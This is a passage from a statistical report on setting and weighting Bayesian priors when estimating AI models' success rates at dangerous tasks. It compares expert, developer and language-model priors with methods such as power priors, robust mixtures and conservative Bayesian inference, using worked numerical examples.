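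Calleo questions how strictly such tests should be read. The score assumes that the questions are independent, but analysts often ask for the same quantity in several regions or years. If something unexpected affects all the answers, even a calibrated expert misses many at once. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%.

Dependence between questions would explain only part of the experts' poor record if it were as strong as Calleo estimated. In the three social science studies behind that estimate, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. At that level of dependence, the usual test would fail about 18% of perfectly calibrated experts (own calculation, assuming that dependence inflates every part of the statistic equally). In Colson and Cooke's review, two thirds of experts failed, although the questions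 in those studies may have been more strongly related.

The problem is probably worse for forecasts about AI, because results on many benchmarks depend on the same overall pace of progress. Calleo shows that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in the underlying errors, no number of questions can provide more information than about 15 independent ones. If a panel misses 50 benchmark forecasts in one year of fast progress, those misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than 50 independent misses would be.

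There is also less evidence on expert judgement in AI risk than in the fields where the Classical Model is established. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to using Bayesian networks.

### What developers predict and what they classify

Developers' priors deserve separate treatment because developers know more than outside experts and have more at stake. They can base their priors on data that nobody else has, such as test results from unreleased models, changes in capability between checkpoints, and records of customer use.

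Developers also have a stake in the estimate. They can use a low estimate of danger to support an earlier release with fewer safeguards, or a high one to advertise how capable a model is. Since the direction of any bias isn't obvious in advance, an evaluator cannot correct for it by moving every developer forecast up or down by a fixed amount.

The best correction would come from the developer's record on dated, numerical forecasts. OpenAI's simulated-deployment project provides two examples: one forecast held up, and the other was about 20 times too low. Both came from a statistical procedure, so they are weak evidence about the personal judgement of OpenAI's staff.

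A few resolved forecasts are not enough to measure calibration. Suppose a developer's 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time, and an outsider calls them overconfident if at least as many misses as observed would have less than a 5% probability when coverage is 90%. With five independent forecasts, the outsider has a 16% chance of detecting the overconfidence. With 20, the chance is 76% (own calculations).

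The safety frameworks in which developers set out how they will manage dangerous capabilities are mostly not built around forecasts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, observe that developers use these frameworks to set capability thresholds, attach safeguards to them and test whether models reach them, but not to set thresholds for the risk itself. A rule of the form "if a model can do this, we will apply that safeguard" assigns no probability to the model being able to do it, so nobody can score the rule for calibration.

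Murray and colleagues also argue that a numerical prediction, such as a tenfold increase in damage, is far easier to prove wrong than a claim that damage will rise "significantly". Current rules don't specify how developers should express their estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul AI summit commitments all recommend assessing systemic risk but largely leave the methods undefined.

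A precautionary classification can be mistaken for a forecast. A developer may treat a model as having passed a threshold because it cannot rule this out, even if it thinks the model probably has not. Suppose the loss from leaving a dangerous model without extra safeguards would be 20 times the cost of the safeguards. The developer should then apply them whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 5% (own calculation).

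Under that policy, a developer could classify ten models as dangerous, find that nine were not, and still have been perfectly calibrated. An analyst who turned each classification into a prior with a mean above 50% would be adding a claim the developer never made. But if the developer publishes the probability at which it classifies a model as dangerous, a classification shows that its estimate was at least that high, and a decision not to classify shows that its estimate was lower.

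Outsiders can also reduce the influence of a developer's interest by fixing the measurement in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and the statistical analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, and the funders had no authority over the design. The outcome of a developer's forecast should likewise count for or against the developer only if the date, measure and test budget were fixed beforehand.

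### Priors elicited from language models

A single SaferAI risk model required each expert to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each round. Because this was so much work for the experts, SaferAI also prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to give estimates in the roles of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

The model's estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that a step in an attack succeeds, were on average within 6% of the human experts' and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. These differences compound because the factors are multiplied to calculate the risk. If two factors are each 70% too low, the result is too low by a factor of 11 (own calculation). Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimates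 of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

Neither set of estimates has been compared with real attacks, so the human experts may be the ones who are wrong. But some of the model's errors can be detected without outside data. For some factors, it predicted that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one that could solve only easier tasks, although its instructions said the stronger system could solve the easier tasks too.

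The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, and they were less consistent in stating more uncertainty when their estimates were further from the group's. Five roles played by one model share its training data and blind spots, so a prior whose width is set by the spread of their estimates will probably be too narrow.

Asking many models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The question came word for word from a survey that 1,321 AI researchers had answered.

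| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |
| Prior sample size implied by the spread (own calculation) | 42 | 1.6 |

The models' answers varied a fifth as much as the researchers'. This is partly because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, while each researcher answered once. With single answers, the models' standard deviation would be roughly 5.8 points (own calculation from the reported reliability), still only a quarter of the researchers'.

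The question has no known answer, so the study cannot show which group is closer to the truth. It does show that the number of models would be a misleading measure of evidence. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo the training data, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, surveys or similar sources. An evaluator who combined the researchers' survey with the models' answers could count the same opinions twice.

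Newer models also agree more closely. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among later ones. Kauk suggests that newer models may share more training data or use more similar alignment methods. If so, a prior taken from the spread of their answers would become narrower each year without any new evidence about the risk.

Newer models and models set to reason for longer agreed more closely in their best guesses of the probability, but their stated ranges had higher upper limits. Each model's own range is therefore a better starting point for the width of a prior than how closely the models agree, although Kauk had no outcomes to test whether those ranges are wide enough.

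## Deciding how much weight the prior gets

An evaluator who does not know which way a prior is wrong can still decide beforehand how much weight to give it. Statisticians have developed several rules for this, and a small example shows how they differ.

Suppose an earlier model failed all 98 attempts at a dangerous task. An analyst who started with a flat prior then has a Beta(1, 99) posterior, with a mean of 1%, and uses it as the prior for a new model, which gets ten attempts. If all ten fail, the 95% upper bound is 2.7%, compared with 24% under a flat prior. But if the new model's true success probability is 10%, fewer than 0.1% of repeated ten-attempt tests would give an upper bound that high (own calculations).

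### Capping the prior sample size

The simplest rule caps the prior sample size n0 at a share of the planned number of attempts. The evaluator states the prior as a number of observations, chooses the share, and weakens the prior if it exceeds the cap. This requires no data on the new model, so the evaluator can publish the cap before testing starts.

The right share depends on how wrong the prior might be, so the limit of about a fifth in O'Hagan and Ročková's galaxy experiment can't serve as a general rule.

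The share should also fall as the sample grows. Suppose the prior mean is too low by half an observation standard deviation, and the evaluator will let the coverage of a 95% upper bound drop by one percentage point. In the normal model, the largest acceptable n0 is then 1.2 for 12 attempts, 2.2 for 100 and 6.0 for 1,000, which is a fall from 10% of the number of attempts to 0.6%.

If the prior gets a fixed share of the weight, its influence doesn't fade as the data grow, and coverage falls sharply in large samples. With the same error in the prior mean and n0 always set to a quarter of the number of observations, a 95% interval has coverage of 96% for 12 observations, 83% for 100 and 4% for 1,000 (own calculations).

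A cap can also make the upper bound too low when the prior mean is close to zero. In the example, a cap of a quarter of the ten attempts allows an n0 of 2.5. If the analyst keeps the mean at 1%, the capped prior is Beta(0.025, 2.475), which puts most of its probability extremely close to zero. After ten failures, its upper bound is 0.7%, compared with 2.7% from the uncapped prior. If the true rate is 1%, the capped prior's upper bound covers it in only 10% of repeated ten-attempt evaluations.

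The analyst can avoid this by keeping the first parameter at 1 and reducing only the second. The capped prior is then Beta(1, 1.5), and its upper bound after ten failures is 23% (own calculations). That is almost the same as the flat-prior bound, so a cap this tight discards nearly all the information from the earlier model's record.

### Checking the prior against the data

A conflict check leaves the prior at full weight unless the data look too surprising. The statistician George Box proposed in 1980 that analysts compare the observed data with the prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible result before any data arrive. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, describe a version by Evans and Moshonov that tests the prior separately from the rest of the model. For pass-or-fail attempts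 it has three steps:

1. Compute the prior predictive probability of every possible number of successes.
2. Add up the probabilities of all results that are no more probable than the observed one. The sum is the p-value.
3. Treat a small p-value, such as one below 5%, as a conflict between prior and data.

The check on the prior assumes that the likelihood is right. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) therefore recommends testing the likelihood first, then the prior, and drawing conclusions about the rate only if neither test finds a problem.

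Under Beta(1, 99), the predictive probability of no successes in ten attempts is 91%, of one success 8.4% and of two 0.7%. The p-value is 100% after no successes, 9% after one and 0.8% after two, so the check finds a conflict only after two or more successes. A model with a true rate of 10%, ten times the prior mean, has two or more successes in only 26% of ten-attempt tests (own calculations). A flat prior can never fail the check, because it makes every number of successes equally probable.

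The normal model shows why the check has so little power with few data. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) gives the p-value for that model, which in the notation used here is

p = 2(1 − Φ(|x̄ − m0| / (s√(1/n0 + 1/n)))).

The term 1/n comes from noise in the data. When n is small, this term makes the denominator large, so even a big gap between the data average x̄ and the prior mean m0 looks unremarkable. A prior that is off by four prior standard deviations fails the check 89% of the time when n equals n0, but only 21% of the time when n is a tenth of n0 (own calculations).

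As n grows, the p-value settles at 2(1 − Φ(k)), where k is the prior distance. A prior that is off by 1.5 standard deviations would get a p-value of 13% even with unlimited data. Nott and colleagues instead propose a statistic that measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, but its p-value also approaches a measure of how far into the prior's tails the true value lies.

An evaluator who finds a conflict between the prior and the data still has to choose another prior. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) recommends a weaker version of the same prior, with a smaller concentration parameter, which in effect caps the prior's weight after the conflict is found. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* warns against making every prior so diffuse that no conflict can arise, because this introduces its own bias.

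Replacing the prior after it conflicts with the data helps with large errors but not with moderate ones. Suppose n equals n0 and the analyst switches to a flat prior whenever the p-value is below 5%.

| Prior distance k | Coverage without the check | Coverage with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 75% |
| 3.2 (k² = 10) | 35% | 63% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% |

(Own calculations in the normal model, for 95% intervals.)

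At k = 2 the check slightly lowers coverage. If the prior is too low, the original interval misses the truth when the data also happen to come out low, but those data agree with the prior, so the check doesn't flag them. It flags a conflict when the data come out high, and in those cases the original interval already contained the truth. The check flags 22% of data sets and the original interval misses the truth in 22%, but these are almost never the same data sets.

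### Discounting past evidence

A power prior reduces the weight of past evidence by a fixed factor. The analyst raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1 before combining it with a vague starting prior. At a power of 1 the old data count in full, and at 0 they have no effect. For pass-or-fail data, this means multiplying the old counts of passes and failures by the power. The yearly discount factor for arrival rates works the same way, except that the analyst applies it every year.

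With a power of 0.1, the earlier model's 98 failures count as 9.8, and the prior becomes Beta(1, 10.8). After ten failures by the new model, the upper bound is 13%, about halfway between the bounds from the full-weight and flat priors.

Discounting can greatly improve coverage even with a prior as badly placed as Beta(20, 100), which came from an earlier model's 120 attempts. With a power of 0.1, it becomes Beta(2, 10), and coverage after ten attempts rises from almost zero to 97% if the true rate is 30%, and to 62% if it is 50% (own calculations).

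The power is hard to choose because it should express how much an earlier model's results reveal about the new one, and the earlier results alone contain no information about that. Estimating the power from the new data is risky when there are few data points. An analyst who picks the power that makes the new results most probable would choose about 0.02 after three successes in ten attempts, but 1 after no successes (own calculations). The old evidence then gets full weight in the case where the new data provide the least information about whether it should.

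Syring and Martin tune a similar exponent, but apply it to the likelihood of the current data. Their algorithm resamples the data, computes a credible region from each resample, and finds the share of regions that contain the estimate from the original data. It then adjusts the exponent until that share matches the nominal coverage. If ten attempts all fail, however, every resample also consists of ten failures, so resampling can't show how the results might have varied.

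### Mixing the expert's prior with a vague one

With a robust mixture prior, the data determine how much the expert's prior counts, within limits that the analyst sets. The analyst starts by giving weight w to the expert's prior and 1 − w to a vague one. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) interprets w as the probability that the source of the informative prior is relevant to the new case.

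The data update each prior separately and also change the weights. If f₁ is the probability of the observed result under the expert's prior and f₀ its probability under the vague prior, the new weight on the expert is

w·f₁ / (w·f₁ + (1 − w)·f₀).

For a Beta(a, b) prior, the probability of s successes in n attempts is the Beta-binomial probability

C(n, s) · B(a + s, b + n − s) / B(a, b),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s attempts out of n, and B is the beta function. Under a flat prior this is 1/(n + 1) for every s.

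Suppose the analyst gives 0.8 to Beta(1, 99) and 0.2 to Beta(1, 1).

| | 3 successes in 10 | 0 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under Beta(1, 99) | 0.053% | 90.8% |
| Probability under Beta(1, 1) | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Weight on the expert's prior afterwards | 2.3% | 97.6% |
| Updated expert component | Beta(4, 106) | Beta(1, 109) |
| Updated vague component | Beta(4, 8) | Beta(1, 11) |
| Posterior mean | 33% | 1.1% |

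(Own calculations.)

After three successes, the mixture puts very little weight on the expert's prior. Its 95% interval runs from 6% to 61%, close to the flat-prior interval of 11% to 61%, whereas the expert's prior alone would give 1% to 8%. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows more generally that the vague component's weight approaches 1 under severe conflict.

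After ten attempts with no successes, the mixture gives the expert's prior more weight than before, and its upper bound is 3.1%. The weight shifts because the flat prior spreads its probability evenly over the eleven possible results, so it gave only a one-in-eleven chance to no successes. If the true rate is 10%, ten attempts produce no successes 35% of the time, and the bound is then too low. Any success raises the bound above 10%, so coverage is 65%. At a true rate of 5%, coverage is only 40%. Starting with equal weights helps a little, raising the bound after ten failures to 5.6% (own calculations).

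In the example, the final weight of 97.6% is the probability that the expert's component is the right one. It does not measure how much old data the analyst has used, and that component still contains the equivalent of 98 earlier failures. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026), which applies these mixtures to clinical trials with outside control groups, likewise states that the weight is not the proportion of outside participants borrowed.

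An analyst can also make the vague prior too vague. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) points out that a very dispersed component looks harmless but shifts weight towards the informative one. A prior that covers an enormous range assigns little probability to any particular result, so the expert's prior can gain weight even when the data contradict it.

This danger is easiest to see with arrival rates, which have no upper limit. Suppose the expert's prior is Gamma(1, 10), with a mean of one event a decade, and it starts with a weight of 80%. Three events then occur in two years. If the vague component is Gamma(1, 1), with a mean of one event a year, the expert prior's weight falls to 14%. If the vague component is Gamma(1, 0.01), with a mean of 100 events a year, the expert prior's weight falls only to 76%.

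*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) recommends choosing the weight and the vague component together, which limits the problem even when the variance is very large. In the arrival example, an analyst who uses Gamma(1, 0.01) as the vague component would have to give the expert prior a starting weight of 17% instead of 80% for its final weight to be 14% (own calculations).

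*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* also describes a variant that combines the mixture with a conflict check. It gives the vague prior the smallest weight at which the data no longer conflict with the mixed prior at the 5% level. With three successes in ten attempts, that weight would be about 7%, and updating would then raise it to 93%. After ten failures there is no conflict, so the vague prior gets zero weight and the bound stays at 2.7% (own calculations).

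### Learning the prior from related models and tasks

An evaluator with results on many models or tasks can estimate the prior from those results instead of asking an expert. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's software for doing this with hierarchical models. The software is meant for nested evaluation data, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, because a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars.

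In its simplest form, the number of correct answers in group j is binomial with success probability pⱼ, and

log(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) = αⱼ, where αⱼ follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

A group can be a task, a subject area or a model. The software estimates every αⱼ together with μ and σ. This method, called partial pooling, moves each group's estimate towards the common mean, and moves it furthest for groups with little data.

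The smaller the spread σ, the stronger the resulting prior. Near a success probability p, σ corresponds to a prior sample size of about 1/(σ²p(1 − p)). If success rates near 50% vary between groups with σ = 1, the other groups together carry as much weight as about 4 attempts. If σ is 0.1, they carry as much weight as about 400 (own derivation).

A few groups provide little information about σ, so the prior on σ matters. Luettgau and colleagues recommend using mildly informative priors and checking that they imply plausible results. In their example with two subject areas, the prior on the spread between areas is the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions correctly, a gap of 1.8 on the log-odds scale. With more than 1,000 answers in each area, the data easily outweighed the prior.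 The same prior would strongly affect the estimates for a model with only ten attempts.

Hierarchical models treat the groups as exchangeable, which is a poor assumption when the newest AI model is much stronger than its predecessors. Suppose earlier models had success rates around 5%, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, so that most fell between 2% and 12%. A new model with a true rate of 30% lies 4.2 standard deviations above their mean. Under a normal approximation on the same scale, its 95% interval would contain the true rate about 1% of the time after ten attempts and 62% of the time after a hundred (own calculations). The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range was even larger.

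An evaluator can add the release date or training compute as a predictor, so that the prior for a new model follows the trend instead of the average. This removes some of the error if the trend continues, but the prior would still be wrong if the trend suddenly broke.

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data and then treat it as known. Kim (2026), in *Poisson Empirical Bayes via Gamma-Smoothed Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood*, develops such intervals for event rates. Each unit i has a count Xᵢ that follows a Poisson distribution with its own rate θᵢ, and all the rates come from one unknown distribution. Kim estimates that distribution as a mixture of Gamma distributions and computes each unit's posterior. A unit's interval consists of all rates whose posterior density exceeds a threshold. Kim uses the same threshold for every unit and sets it so that average coverage is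 95%.

Kim's method can produce much shorter intervals. In simulations with 1,000 units, its average coverage was between 94.7% and 95.1% under four generating distributions, two of which were not Gamma mixtures. In one of the four settings, its intervals averaged 1.65 in length, compared with 4.92 for the standard exact interval and 3.69 for the robust intervals of Armstrong and colleagues. On goals scored by 745 ice hockey players, where the true rates are unknown, Kim's intervals were 20% shorter than the exact ones.

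The 95% coverage is an average over units, so Hoff's warning about outlying groups applies here too. In the setting with the length of 1.65, the average rate is 0.75, and about one unit in 4,000 has a rate above five. Even if an analyst knew the generating distribution exactly, their ordinary 95% credible intervals would cover a rate of five only 24% of the time (own calculations).

Evaluators rarely have 1,000 comparable units. They might have that many when they count events across many kinds of query, but the arrival of new capabilities is a single series. AISI's record of about 30 systems in two years would give a much rougher estimate of the prior.

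### The most pessimistic prior that fits a partial belief

Conservative Bayesian inference starts with a belief that an assessor can justify, such as 90% confidence that a rate is below some bound. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief, and the assessor uses whichever gives the most pessimistic answer to the question at hand. Engineers developed the approach for safety-critical software, where the event to avoid is a failure. The formulas below instead count a model's successes at a dangerous task, since those are the events to avoid here.

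Salako and Zhao review the basic theorem for upper bounds. Suppose the assessor has confidence q that the rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most b, a larger value. After n attempts without a success, the worst prior puts probability q exactly at ε and the rest just above b. Among the rates up to ε, ε itself makes the clean record least likely. Among the rates above b, those closest to b make it most likely. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

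q(1 − ε)ⁿ / (q(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − b)ⁿ).

A Beta(1, 99) prior puts 90% of its probability on success rates below 2.3%. If the evaluator assumes only that 90% figure, not the rest of the distribution, and the new model fails all ten attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate can be as high as 9.3%. If the evaluator can justify only 70% confidence that the rate is below 2.3%, the bound can be as high as 21% (own calculations).

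In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive a related bound, the lowest possible probability that the next m attempts all pass without the bad event. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and gives each one a probability, without saying how that probability is spread inside the interval. They prove that the worst prior puts all of each interval's probability at a single point.

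After n attempts without a bad event, a single rate y* determines where those points lie:

- In an interval below y*, the probability sits at the upper end.
- In an interval above y*, it sits at the lower end.
- In the interval that contains y*, it sits at y* itself.

The worst-case probability φ of no bad event in the next m attempts satisfies

φ = (1 − y*)ᵐ(n + m)/n,

and φ must also equal the probability that this prior gives after updating. Exactly one pair of values meets both conditions. The rate y* is the most damaging compromise, because the clean record has already made much higher rates implausible and much lower rates would cause little trouble.

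In the example, the evaluator assigns 90% probability to rates up to 2.3% and 10% to higher rates. After ten failures, y* is 9.1% and φ is 77%, so the chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts could be as high as 23%. That chance is 8% under the full Beta(1, 99) prior and 48% under a flat prior (own calculations).

This caution can require much more testing. In Salako and Muhammad's example, an assessor wants a 99.01% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. Under a flat prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor instead states only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three failure-rate intervals, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000, the same claim takes 46,861 failure-free demands. The worst prior that fits those probabilities puts 99.99% of its probability at a failure rate of about 0.024% (own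 calculation).

After a single bad event, the worst prior moves the lowest interval's probability to a rate of exactly zero, which the event has ruled out. If the assessor specified only two intervals, the worst-case probability φ is then zero however many clean attempts there are, so avoiding this requires at least three. The upper-bound version has the same weakness. After one success in ten attempts, 90% confidence in a rate below 2.3% supports no upper bound below 100% (own derivation).

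Salako and Muhammad argue that the stated interval probabilities represent the assessor's beliefs, and that the discrete prior is only the most cautious interpretation of them. This is their reply to the objection that such priors are degenerate, since nobody believes a rate must take one of two or three exact values. As the assessor adds more and narrower intervals, the result converges to that of ordinary Bayesian inference. Critics can also object that a worst-case probability of zero is absurdly pessimistic for software that has nearly always worked. Salako and Muhammad call this reaction misguided, because the method is only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow.

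The reply answers the charge of degeneracy better than the objection about how much testing the method requires. It correctly attributes the pessimism to what the assessor has left unspecified, but an evaluator who cannot specify more may need ten times as many tests, and a cyber-range attempt can take days. Salako and Muhammad accept that very demanding reliability claims will require partial beliefs that strongly influence the result. The method also does not protect against overconfidence in the stated belief, and experts' record on AI gives reason to worry about that.

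An assessor can also be pessimistic about the assumption that attempts are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) keep an ordinary continuous prior on the failure rate and take the worst case only over how the tests depend on each other. In their paper on correlated tests, they find that if an assessor gives any probability to positive dependence, a long enough clean record lowers confidence in an upper bound on the failure rate. Such a record may mean that the tests were unusually easy or that the grader overlooked the bad events.

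The decline does not occur if the assessor has some confidence that the rate is exactly zero, as engineers may have for a simple reactor protection system. With 70% confidence in a rate of zero and 5% in positive dependence, confidence in a bound of one in 10,000 levels off at 93% (own calculation from their formula). An evaluator can rarely claim that a capable model's success rate is exactly zero.

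### The methods applied to the same ten attempts

The table applies each method to the example of 98 earlier failures and ten new attempts. If the prior was right, ten new failures are the likely result, because a model with a true rate of 1% fails all ten attempts 90% of the time. The upper bound after ten failures therefore shows how much precision each method loses by being cautious about a correct prior. The last two columns show how well each method protects against a prior that was too low. A power prior protects well against a moderate error but less well against a large one, because it discounts the earlier data by the same amount regardless of the new results. A mixture does better when the error is large, because successes then reduce the weight it gives the prior.

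| Method | What it needs besides the ten attempts | Upper bound after 0 in 10 | Coverage if the true rate is 10% | Coverage if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight, Beta(1, 99) | The prior | 2.7% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Cap, Beta(1, 1.5) | A limit on n0 | 23% | 100% | 97% |
| Conflict check, then a flat prior | A p-value threshold (5%) | 2.7% | 26% | 85% |
| Power prior | Past results and a power (0.1) | 13% | 100% | 62% |
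| Robust mixture | A vague prior and a weight (0.8 on the expert) | 3.1% | 65% | 85% |
| Hierarchical or empirical Bayes | Results on many comparable models or tasks | Lower if earlier models were alike | Poor if the new model is unlike them | Poor if the new model is unlike them |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | One partial belief (90% below 2.3%) | 9.3% | 65% | 97% |
| Flat prior | Nothing | 24% | 100% | 97% |

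(Own calculations for 95% upper bounds, assuming independent attempts with one constant success probability. For conservative Bayesian inference, every test with at least one success counts as covered, because the upper bound is then 100%.)
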